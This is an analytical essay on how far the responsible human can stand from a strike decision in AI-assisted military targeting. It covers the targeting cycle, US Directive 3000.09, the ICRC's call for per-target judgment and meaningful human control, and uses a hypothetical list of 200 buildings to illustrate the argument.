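# How Far From a Decision the Responsible Human Can Stand in AI-Assisted Targeting

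## How a strike is decided and what it means to be responsible for it

In AI-assisted targeting, software searches satellite images, intercepted calls and older intelligence files, and proposes people or objects for armed forces to attack. A person then approves or refuses the strike. When critics ask who is responsible for a mistake, governments tend to point to that person. In 2026 a US defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own, and that military leaders keep control of each engagement (Amoussou, 2026, *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*).

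The person formally responsible for a strike may be a general who approved a long list of targets two days earlier and never saw a photograph of the building. Whether the general is responsible in more than name depends partly on how a strike is decided and partly on what "responsible" means. People use the word in at least four senses.

### From the commander's aims to the damage report

The targeting cycle is the military term for the sequence that leads to a strike and then to the assessment of its results. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides the American version into six phases, which overlap in practice. The Pentagon approved a newer edition in April 2026 but, according to Amoussou, has not published it, so the 2018 text is a guide to the outline and not to the current wording. A joint force commander, typically a general or admiral, heads the process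 and directs land, sea and air forces together.

The targeting cycle begins with the commander setting out what the operation should achieve, which kinds of target take priority, how the force must identify them, and who may approve targets on the commander's behalf.

Most of the work happens in the next step, target development. Analysts study how an enemy system, such as air defence or fuel supply, works and which parts of it matter. They open an electronic folder for each candidate target and fill it with images, locations and reasons for targeting it. An error in the folder can pass into every later step. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes a warning, printed in bold in a Pentagon manual, that careless target development can in extreme cases do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

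Several checks follow. In vetting, intelligence agencies outside the command give a second opinion on what the target is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional and advise against requiring it for every target, because that would swamp the agencies. An agency's doubts do not bind the commander, and its replies do not "reduce or share in the risk of a strike". In validation, a board asks whether attacking the target would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the force's own orders on when it may fire.

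Staff also compare the target with the no-strike list, a register of places such as hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites. Attacking a listed place is not always a crime. A place may be listed for policy reasons alone, as Germany recorded in a reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), and a hospital or school can lose its protection if enemy troops use it. If that happens, the American procedure requires the commander to have the place removed from the list before anyone authorises a strike. It is harder to catch a protected place that is missing from the list, because a barracks that became a clinic last year is listed only if somebody noticed the change and entered it.

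Allies disagree about how to treat a normally civilian object when it is unclear whether it is helping the enemy. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), staff should presume that it is not. The United States entered a reservation because, in its view, the law contains no such presumption, and applying one might demand more certainty than combat allows. Two officers with the same limited evidence could therefore begin with different assumptions about the object.

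In the third phase, specialists match weapons to the target and estimate the harm to civilians. The law forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage, a rule known as proportionality. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that the decision must not rest on a casualty estimate alone. When the expected harm exceeds set criteria, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. This referral depends on the staff having seen the risk, so a strike on a clinic that the file describes as a barracks would not be referred.

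Military lawyers advise throughout but do not approve the strike. They review the choice of targets and weapons, and the United States told NATO that its own procedure requires intelligence, operations and legal staff to look at each target.

Approval is the fourth phase. Staff merge the nominations, which are proposals to attack particular people or objects, into one ranked list. The commander approves, rejects or changes the list, usually after hearing a summary based on short briefs that the staff have condensed from each folder. Van Hoofstat (2017), in *Targeting*, gave a sample entry about the length of a slide. It names a headquarters as the target, a 500-pound bomb as the weapon and "neutralize" as the desired effect. It puts the target at the highest of five collateral damage levels, with two figures, 250 and 12, that appear to be expected casualties by day and by night, and it restricts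 the attack to night. It lists human informants and intercepted signals as sources, but gives no date for either.

The list may also hold more targets than the force can attack in the period. Priorities shift and aircraft break down, so a commander who approves the list has not settled which targets the force will hit.

In the fifth phase, units plan their missions and carry out the strikes. This phase includes a second check of whether the targets are still at the locations listed in the file and still matter. If it becomes apparent that a target is no longer lawful, the force must cancel or suspend the attack. This is one of the feasible precautions, the practicable steps that the law of war requires before an attack. In the last phase, damage assessment, analysts estimate what the weapon did to the target and the area around it, and may recommend another strike.

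This describes planned attacks, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call deliberate targeting. Short-notice attacks, or dynamic targeting, usually take place within the current 24 hours. For example, when a missile launcher comes out of a tunnel, the force has to find it, fix its position, track it, decide, strike and assess before it disappears again. The same general standards of intelligence apply, but the Joint Chiefs accept that the file may hold less detail. A single aircraft with both sensors and weapons can do nearly all of this, with a much shorter approval process. For urgent targets, the Joint Chiefs would give the power to attack to whichever command post has the best information and a direct line to the crew, whereas in planned targeting the information is shortened as it is passed up to the person who holds that power.

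In a hybrid approach, a commander may approve a description in advance, such as a mobile ballistic missile or a particular enemy leader, for immediate attack whenever and wherever the force finds a match. The commander has then approved the description, but not yet a strike on any individual launcher.

### Where the software comes in

An AI decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions to people, but does not itself release a weapon. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The Pentagon adopted a similar definition of autonomous weapons in 2012, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published at the time.

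Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compared the two for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. An autonomous weapon operates only during the strike phase, while decision support can be used at almost any point in the targeting cycle. Blanchard and Bruun think its use for setting overall aims is still more aspiration than fact. In target development, software can nominate people whose daily movements resemble those of known suspects. During the strike phase it can track a target or suggest a weapon, and afterwards it can help estimate the damage.

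Computers have long been part of targeting. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff already described targeting automation as "decision support technology", meaning databases, electronic folders and programs that calculate weapon effects. They warned that automatic data feeds, such as weather data, could lead people to decide on inaccurate or expired information. Newer systems also propose targets. The revised American doctrine reportedly allows AI to start some steps of the targeting cycle under human supervision, while the existing rules have a person start each one. The American military uses one such system, Maven, in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

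*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how a session with such a system might go. Analysts ask the system to find and rank targets in an area. It returns a list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. Then new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, and the analyst asks for options that use only the forces already on station. The one available munition has a larger blast radius. The analyst, the commander and a lawyer weigh the chance of escape against the extra danger to civilians.

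People make every decision in this story, but they choose from options that the software drew up. The memo's complaint is that the system has shaped each choice before a person makes it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision support, because policymakers assumed that a tool that only advises leaves human judgment intact.

The assumption has some basis. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to an attack only if a person believes it and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun call this risk indirect and say that reducing it means making sure that users can challenge or disregard a wrong output. But the approver is a safeguard only if he or she is in a position to notice the mistake.

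The same weapon can also be either kind of system, depending on how it is used. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which an operator decides to fire, and an automatic mode, in which it fires by itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* similarly says that some newer weapons could work fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. An approver with two seconds to object to a recommendation is not obviously better placed than an operator watching a weapon in automatic mode.

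### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose somebody says that the general is responsible for a strike. They might mean any of the following.

- **Task.** It is the general's job to see that the work gets done.
- **Authority.** The general has the power to order the strike or to stop it.
- **Accountability.** The general must explain the decision to someone who can impose consequences, such as a superior, a minister or a parliament.
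- **Liability.** The law exposes the general to punishment, or to a duty to pay compensation.

Official texts do not distinguish these senses of responsibility. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use the task sense when they call target development the responsibility of the joint force, and the authority sense when they call the commander "ultimately responsible" for validating targets. NATO's principles for military AI, as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website, require that "clear human responsibility shall apply", which an officer could satisfy in any of the four senses.

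Someone can easily be responsible for a strike in one of these senses but not in another. An analyst who builds a target folder has a task but no authority, since the commander can reject even an excellent folder. A commander who delegates approval to a subordinate has handed over the decision but will probably still have to explain the result. An officer who takes over the command the morning after a strike may have to explain it as the first duty of the job, despite having had neither the task nor the authority when the strike took place. A government may pay compensation to a family even though no court punishes anyone.

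Most of the argument arises when someone has authority over a strike without liability for it. A general who approves a strike in good faith, based on a file that turns out to be wrong, had full power over the decision but may have committed no crime. Conversely, a pilot who had no say in the target list may face trial for bombing a building after seeing that it is a clinic. Criminal law has a separate rule, command responsibility, for superiors who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. This rule covers one route to liability and does not address the other three senses of responsibility.

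A rule that names a responsible person may achieve less than it seems to. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that the Pentagon designate a specific individual as accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target. On its own, this determines who must explain the engagement but doesn't give that person more time or information. Presumably for this reason, they also recommend in the same memo that human operators carefully review each AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle.

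### Four measures of distance

What a person can do with authority, and what they can later explain, depends on how close they were to the decision. Blanchard and Bruun describe the geographic, temporal and epistemic (knowledge-related) distance between an autonomous weapon's strike and its operator. Time and knowledge apply directly to decision support too. Geography matters less, since a drone crew on another continent may watch a house for hours while a general in the next valley sees one line of a table. In a large organisation, rank and the length of the target list matter more, so the four measures of distance are time, knowledge, rank and list length.

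Distance in *rank* is the number of levels of command between the approver and the person who releases the weapon. Distance in *time* is the interval between the approval and the strike. *Targets per approval* is the number of separate attacks one decision covers, which has no fixed limit when a commander approves a description in advance. Distance in *knowledge* is the gap between what the approver knows about a target and the facts that bear on whether to attack it, including the age of the evidence.

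The age of an approval is easy to confuse with the age of the evidence behind it, but a commander can approve a strike one minute before it happens on the basis of a six-year-old record. Faster software shortens the time between approval and strike and may not make the evidence any more current. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported on an effort to supply options faster, but an option that arrives within seconds can still rest on an old record.

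### Two hundred buildings

An invented case shows how the measures work together. A decision-support system searches a military's records and nominates 200 buildings as enemy depots, barracks and command posts. The newest evidence is less than a month old for 150 of them, up to two years old for 30, and more than five years old for 20. Five analysts check 40 folders each, and a lawyer reviews the list. The general then receives a one-hour briefing with one line for each building, giving its type, the proposed weapon and the expected civilian harm. The general approves all 200, and the strikes take place two days later. Building 137, listed as a barracks on the basis of a six-year-old record, is now a clinic.

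| | Rank | Time before the strike | Targets per decision | Knowledge of building 137 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Far: three levels above the pilot | Far: two days | Far: 200 | Far: one line, with no date |
| Analyst | Outside the chain of command for the strike | Farther: five days | Near: one folder at a time | Near: the whole folder, with the date |
| Lawyer | Outside it too, as an adviser | Far: three days | Far: 200 | In between: the line and any legal warning |
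| Pilot | Near: releases the weapon | Near: seconds | Near: one | Far: coordinates and an aimpoint |

No one was close to the decision on every measure. The analyst knew that the record was old but could not order or forbid anything. The pilot was present at the strike but had no reason to think that the coordinates were wrong. The general had the authority but was far from the decision on all four measures. The general had an hour for 200 buildings, which is 18 seconds each even if none of that hour went to the plan as a whole.

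If the general approved the list ten minutes before the strikes instead of two days before, the distance in time would almost disappear, but the clinic would be no safer because its record would still be six years old. Suppose instead that the general still approved the list two days ahead, but the briefing had a column with the date of the newest evidence for each building. The general's rank and the number of buildings to approve, 200, would also be unchanged. But the general could see which 20 records were old, hold those buildings back, and approve the other 180. The column would close much of the gap in knowledge, at least for this kind of error. It would not help if the software had misread a recent photograph.

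A longer list is also more likely to contain a mistake. Suppose that one nomination in a hundred is wrong and that the errors are independent. A general who approves one building runs a 1 per cent risk of a mistake. If the general approves 200, the expected number of mistakes is two, and the chance that there are none is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. The general can then be fairly confident that the list includes a building that nobody should bomb, but has no particular reason to doubt any one line. It is not obvious what to call that state of mind.

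Of the four senses of responsibility, the general in this example plainly had the authority and will presumably have to explain the decision, while the analysts had the task of checking. Liability is still open and depends on what each of them knew or should have found out. We still can't tell from this whether the general's responsibility was real at the moment of approval. It would be empty if the general had no real opportunity to find a reason to refuse building 137, and could afterwards say only that it was on the list and the staff had followed the procedure. Armies have long had busy, senior generals approve strikes in advance, so some distance must be tolerable. The question is which kinds of distance can grow without making the responsibility empty: rank, time, the number of targets per approval, or knowledge.

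## The view that a distant commander can answer for the strike

The general who approved building 137 had one line of text about it. The American government and some scholars of command would say that the general can still answer for the strike. On their view, a commander is responsible for choosing the means of an attack and setting its limits, and can do both properly from far away. In June 2026, a Pentagon official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

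### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It separately requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to do so with appropriate care and within the law of war.

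People can exercise their judgment well before the strike. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that human judgment means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Someone has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also points out that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

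The directive does not contain the phrase "in the loop", though people often suppose that it requires a human in that position, meaning someone who must act before each attack. The official who spoke to NOTUS implied that it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, had already pointed out that the phrase was not in the 2012 version.

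Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. So a commander who approves attacks on any mobile launcher of a certain type, as in the hybrid approach to targeting, has not yet selected a target in this sense. A weapon that searched for such launchers on its own would count as autonomous.

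Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. In the first review, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs check that the design allows for human judgment. They also check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. In the second review, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research, and the three officials look for adequate training, controls that operators can understand, a completed legal review, and evidence from realistic tests. If the algorithms, targets or setting change substantially, the weapon must go through the approval process again from the beginning.

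Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming objects. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit the waivers and make the reviews transparent, and noted that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has also used armed drones. Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, no weapon was known to have gone through it by 2019. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes how little the Pentagon said about the reviews after it revised the directive.

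The gap over decision support that Rosen and Anderson-Samways noted appears to come from the directive's exclusion of "systems that are not weapon systems". If a weapon's own software ranks targets or points them out to an operator, the weapon is semi-autonomous and must meet the requirements on judgment and testing. Those requirements do not seem to cover a program that does the same work in a headquarters.

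The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about 3 September, to update it. Just Security still described the update as pending in late July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December. The 2023 version is therefore the latest that outsiders can read, though an unannounced revision is possible. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense, worried that a hurried update might shorten testing or limit commanders' judgment.

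Congress may also write the standard into law. A defence bill that a Senate committee finished drafting on 10 June would codify both the standard and the review process, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. NOTUS reports that the draft would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate levels of human judgment. That would extend the standard from weapons to decision support. The bill had not reached the Senate floor at the time of the NOTUS report.

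### How much judgment is "appropriate"

The directive deliberately leaves "appropriate" undefined. The American government has called it "a flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, situations and even functions of a single weapon. The quotation comes from *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post, mainly about OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Just Security traces the same position to a 2016 statement by the US Mission to the United Nations.

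There is a decent case for flexibility. The crew of a warship under missile attack has seconds, while the staff planning a raid on a depot has days. Requiring a fixed amount of human attention per target would either rule out the ship's defences or demand almost nothing of the planners. Even the critics at Astral Codex Ten accept that some automatic missile defences are clearly appropriate. They object that the institution that wants to use the weapon also decides what is appropriate. The standard's wording leaves unclear whether the general's hour for 200 buildings, or 18 seconds each, would be enough.

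American diplomats have defended the same latitude at the UN talks on autonomous weapons. In *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), they said that the law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive harm and take precautions. They said it does not require "human control" as such, which is at most a way of meeting those requirements. In 2025 they also objected to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", calling it a new term and not a legal requirement, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter from the talks by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

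The United States focuses on intent instead of control. Its *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) identifies the key issue as whether machines help carry out what commanders and operators intend. That intent can be far removed from the individual target. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists, among the uses of autonomous functions, attacks on specific targets that the commander did not know about when activating the weapon.

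### The argument in premises

The fullest philosophical defence comes from Lukas Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter from a Pentagon institute for security studies in Hawaii. Put together with the American papers, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. To be responsible for a strike, a person needs authority over it and knowledge of how the chosen means will behave. The person need not see every target.
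2. Commanders can gain that knowledge through testing, and can limit what goes wrong through rules of engagement and careful delegation. They did this with artillery and cruise missiles.
3. People closer to the target are not reliably better judges of whether to attack it.
4. Faster and better-informed strikes may spare civilians, so an insistence on closeness can cost lives.

On this view, a distant commander can answer for the strike. Protecting civilians is a reason to want this kind of command, but it does little to show that the commander is responsible, because a strike could spare civilians by luck with nobody properly in charge.

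### Knowing the system and knowing the target

In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States repeated its view that the law is concerned with how people use a weapon and what they expect it to do, not with how sophisticated it is. Filler similarly holds that commanders must be able to foresee the effects of what they use, and neither standard requires them to see an image of the target.

The objection is that knowing how well a system performs on average does not verify any particular target. A missile is used after somebody has chosen what to hit, but nominating software does part of the choosing, so knowing how it behaves includes knowing how often it misidentifies buildings.

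Suppose the software's error rate across the general's 200 buildings still averages 1 per cent but varies with the age of the evidence. It is wrong about 0.2 per cent of the 150 buildings with recent evidence, 1 per cent of the 30 with evidence up to two years old, and 7 per cent of the 20 with evidence more than five years old. The expected number of mistakes is still two, but 1.4 of them are among the 20 buildings with the oldest evidence. The average alone does not show this, but a general who knows the rate for each group can order that buildings with evidence more than two years old be left off the list. The expected number of mistakes then drops to 0.6, and the chance of a list with no mistakes rises from about 13 per cent to about 55 per cent.

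This is quite a good result for the defenders of distant command. The general removed most of the danger, including the danger to the clinic, without learning anything about an individual building. It also shows that the defenders need to insist that a commander know more than the average, which would have been useless here.

The remaining 0.6 is harder for the defenders, because the general does not know which of the 180 buildings is wrong, if any is. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which allows for some. The defenders can add, correctly, that no army has ever been certain of its targets. But a tolerable error rate across a list doesn't establish that anyone took proper care over each building on it, and the law of war imposes a separate duty to verify targets.

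### Artillery, cruise missiles and scouts

Filler places AI at the end of a long development. Artillery, strategic bombing and precision missiles each moved the people using force further from those it harms, and the telegraph, the radio and the intercontinental missile each shortened the time for decisions. Filler thinks AI speeds up this development without changing the moral structure. Artillery batteries routinely fire at ground they cannot see, and few people conclude that nobody is responsible for the shells.

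The comparison works for physical distance but less well for knowledge, because shells and software go wrong in different ways. How far a shell lands from its aimpoint depends on factors such as the barrel, the charge and the wind. Testers can measure the error on a range, and the results will hold up fairly well in the next war. Whether software is right to identify a building as a barracks depends on what people have done there since the last photograph, and an enemy may be trying to disguise the building's use.

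In Filler's example, an algorithm trained in cities learns to flag certain behaviour as hostile, and an army then uses it in the countryside, where the same behaviour is ordinary civilian life. The software works as designed. Filler blames the person who relied on its certification without considering the setting, and concludes that commanders may not use a system, however advanced, if they cannot reliably understand it in the setting where they mean to use it. A simpler, more predictable system may be the better choice.

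The argument therefore depends on testing systems in the conditions of use and retesting them as those conditions change. The directive requires this for weapons, including tests against adversaries who adapt. The requirements are looser for decision support outside a weapon. The Pentagon's general principles for AI call for testing within defined uses, and the White House memorandum calls for testing all the AI that the national security agencies adopt, but neither requires three senior officials to approve a headquarters program. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds. If the office then lacks the staff to run tests, commanders cannot learn from them.

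The software's output is more like a scout's report than a shell. Filler makes a similar comparison between trusting an algorithm without question and ordering fire on an unverified report. Armies have always acted on reports, and some were wrong. But an officer who doubts a scout can ask what he saw, from where, and how long ago. The parallel holds only if the commander or someone on the staff can get similar information from the software and has time to review it.

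### The captain asleep in her cabin

Filler's strongest argument for delegation is an example from the US Navy. A captain is asleep when her ship negligently collides with another. The Navy still relieves her of command, because a captain remains responsible for the ship when she leaves the bridge. Filler adds that leaders lose their posts for failing to build an organisation that acts responsibly without constant supervision, not for every failure. In the same way, a commander who sets limits for an automated system and lets it work within them delegates the execution but remains responsible for it.

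The example shows that someone can be accountable for an event they did not see. But the captain left the ship with a trained officer, who could notice a danger her orders didn't mention, wake her if in doubt, and refuse an unlawful instruction. He may also lose his career over the collision. Software can report low confidence if its makers have built that in, but it faces no such penalty and may not detect that a situation is unusual.

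Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm should now hunt them one by one, and whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible if the swarm attacks unlawfully. A pilot in that position could radio back and ask. Filler would presumably blame a careless order, since Filler sees the ethical risk in being vague about intent rather than in the machine's speed. The directive supports that answer by requiring a weapon that cannot finish an attack as intended to stop or seek further input, but this covers only situations that somebody foresaw.

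Filler describes software both as a tool, like a rifle, and as something to which a commander delegates, like a subordinate. If the software is a tool, a person must still supply the judgment that a subordinate would have supplied, just as the person holding a rifle judges whether a man is a soldier. If it is a delegate, the commander needs grounds for trusting its judgment, but Filler denies that software has judgment. Filler accepts that it can be reliable, but defines reliability as consistency with a specification.

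Defenders of the general can argue, at least for decision support, that the general delegated to the analysts, who are people, and the analysts used a tool. The general is then in the same position as the captain, provided the analysts do the work of the officer on the bridge. If each of them only confirms what the software proposed, the general has in effect delegated to the software. Filler, following the political theorist Toni Erskine, calls it abdication when commanders treat an output as an authoritative determination.

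### Whether the people nearby judge better

People close to the fighting are often frightened, tired or angry, and some soldiers have committed crimes as a result. They can also misread what is in front of them, as the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes did when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A general two days and three ranks removed from the strike is calmer. Filler also reports research suggesting that drone crews, who watch people for long periods in high definition, often feel closer to them, and says that remote systems can allow more time for checking and reduce errors.

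This is fair evidence against the idea that physical closeness makes for good judgment. But the drone crew, though far away, may know the target better than anyone else in the force, which is a plausible reason for its fewer errors. The general has only one line about each building, so the comparison does not support the view that the general can answer for the strike.

*Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (Ringquist and Thompson, 2026), by two instructors at the US Army's staff college, raises a different worry. Drawing on Aristotle, they argue that practical wisdom comes from repeated deliberation about particular cases, and that officers who keep deferring to software lose the habit, even when the software is more accurate than they are. The general may then be a sound judge today only because he spent 25 years making such decisions by hand, and the officers now coming up will not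 have had that practice. Ringquist and Thompson argue from philosophy and do not measure any loss of skill, so their argument is a reason for concern more than a finding. They do not oppose the tools, but want training that guards against overreliance. Filler shares the worry about lost skill and looks to disciplined leadership to prevent it.

### Whether speed spares civilians

The United States (2019) told the UN talks that autonomy in weapons could reduce the risk of civilian casualties and make incidents easier to investigate. Filler turns this into a moral demand, arguing that a commander is at fault for refusing a more precise, properly constrained system and keeping a slower human process that kills more bystanders.

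If the system is more precise, that seems right. But the American paper says only that the technology could help, while Filler's commander already knows that it does. The number of wrong buildings hit also depends on the number of strikes. If software halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong building, from 2 per cent to 1, but its speed lets the force carry out 300 strikes instead of 100, the number of wrong buildings hit rises from two to three. Gallego made the related point to NOTUS that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill, and so easier to go to war. The defenders can reply that more strikes may end a war sooner, which is possible but hard to show.

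### Someone to answer to

All of this assumes that somebody will demand an answer. Filler sees a danger that leaders will use software as a "moral car wash", and feel that a system authorised violence that they authorised themselves. Filler also thinks that software can help hold commanders to account, because its logs may show what a commander was told and which options the commander rejected. But the logs are only evidence, and a superior, a court or a legislature has to use them.

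Michael Horowitz, whom the Pentagon put in charge of updating the directive in 2022, agrees that keeping humans responsible and accountable is the right way to govern military AI. But in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he warns that such a framework works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances, and he doubts that many will trust the present White House to do so. He also reads the June memorandum as making commanders responsible for the appropriate use of AI, but the clause that holds them "responsible and accountable" refers only to obligations about free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' civil liberties, and does not mention strikes.

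## The view that a person must judge each attack

A general who knows how often the software is wrong still does not know whether building 137 is a barracks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks somebody has to answer that question before the strike, and a number of lawyers and soldiers agree. They object mainly to an approval given without any judgment about this particular building, and less to the general's rank or the two days between approval and strike.

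### The duty to verify

The legal basis is Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article is addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must take every feasible step to check that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as possible, and refrain from disproportionate attacks. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains that what is "feasible" depends on humanitarian as well as military considerations. Attackers need up-to-date information and must keep collecting it until launch. Instructions issued in advance are not a sufficient precaution.

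Suppose that recent satellite photographs of the 200 buildings exist, and that an analyst needs half an hour to compare one with the file. Rechecking the 20 buildings with the oldest records would take ten hours, or two hours for each of the five analysts, who have two days. That seems practicable. Rechecking all 200 would take each analyst 20 hours, which is possible only if they do little else. So the duty plausibly requires rechecking the 20 buildings, which might well have saved the clinic, but may not require rechecking all 200.

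The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so it is bound only by the parts that are also customary law. It accepts much of Article 57 as customary. In 1987 Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, said that Washington supported the principle of taking all practicable precautions to minimise civilian harm, and of warning civilians when circumstances permit. The Pentagon's law of war manual requires feasible precautions to verify that a target is military. Under a 2023 revision, commanders are also to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The revision brought the manual closer to the NATO doctrine against which the United States had entered a reservation. Washington denies that one paragraph of Article 57 is customary law, the duty to choose the target that endangers civilians least when several offer a similar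 advantage.

The two sides therefore mostly agree that someone must verify the target, but they disagree about what counts as verification when software has done most of the examining.

### Why the judgment has to be about this target

Tanks, warships and military radars are military by nature, but most buildings are not. A hotel, for example, is a lawful target only while it contributes to the enemy's military action, such as by housing troops, and only if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at that moment. When the troops leave, it is a civilian object again. The ICRC concludes that forces may not classify objects as targets wholesale or in advance, except to some extent those that are military by nature. Whether a person may lawfully be attacked can change in seconds. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much the same to a sensor as one about to raise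 it to fire.

Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes a case of wholesale classification. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, using software to find targets without operator control. They had been trained to attack fuel canisters, some of which stood near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and killed three civilians who were running for shelter. Moffett argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets was probably a war crime. But the deaths came from a navigation error, so better judgment about canisters would not necessarily have prevented them.

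Proportionality raises a different difficulty. Someone has to decide whether expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, argues that over-reliance on computational models can displace this judgment and make civilian harm seem normal. For example, a force might come to accept any strike expected to kill fewer civilians than a preset number, even though killing three civilians to destroy one parked lorry could well be excessive.

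### What the Red Cross asks for

The ICRC wants a treaty on autonomous weapons that would ban those whose effects the user cannot predict and those that target people directly. The rest could be used only against objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, and with limits on the area, duration and number of strikes. Moffett reports that in August 2026 the ICRC and the United Nations warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line" on the autonomous targeting of humans. The ICRC (2026) also worries that bringing AI into targeting will erode existing legal limits.

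The ICRC's demands on decision support are milder. In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, it accepts that such tools may help commanders to find civilians, estimate harm and choose a less destructive weapon. But a person must still determine whether the attack is lawful, using all the information reasonably available. The ICRC calls someone who launches an attack solely on the software's output "a human rubber stamp". It recommends that users cross-check every output against other intelligence, and that interfaces show how current the underlying data are, which the general's briefing did not do. It also recommends "tactical patience", which can mean slowing down at certain points to leave time for thought.

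Like Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the lawyers Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo think that regulators have paid too little attention to such tools. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), they look for legal risks throughout the targeting cycle, not only at the moment of the strike. The ICRC adds that when systems feed into one another, an error in the first can spread through the rest. Blanchard and Bruun warn that in the worst case, an operator would passively approve whatever the system recommends, and the force would in effect be using decision support as an autonomous weapon.

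### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. The phrase means that a person has enough information, time and power over an attack to make it their own decision, which takes more than pressing the button.

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, *tracking*, is that the whole system, including people and machines, responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation. The second, *tracing*, is that the outcome can be traced to at least one person who helped design or use the system, understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly blame them for its effects.

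One way to check for tracking is to change a relevant fact and ask whether the outcome would change too. The process fails this test in the case of Building 137. The building had become a clinic, which was a very strong reason to spare it, but nothing in the process responded to that fact.

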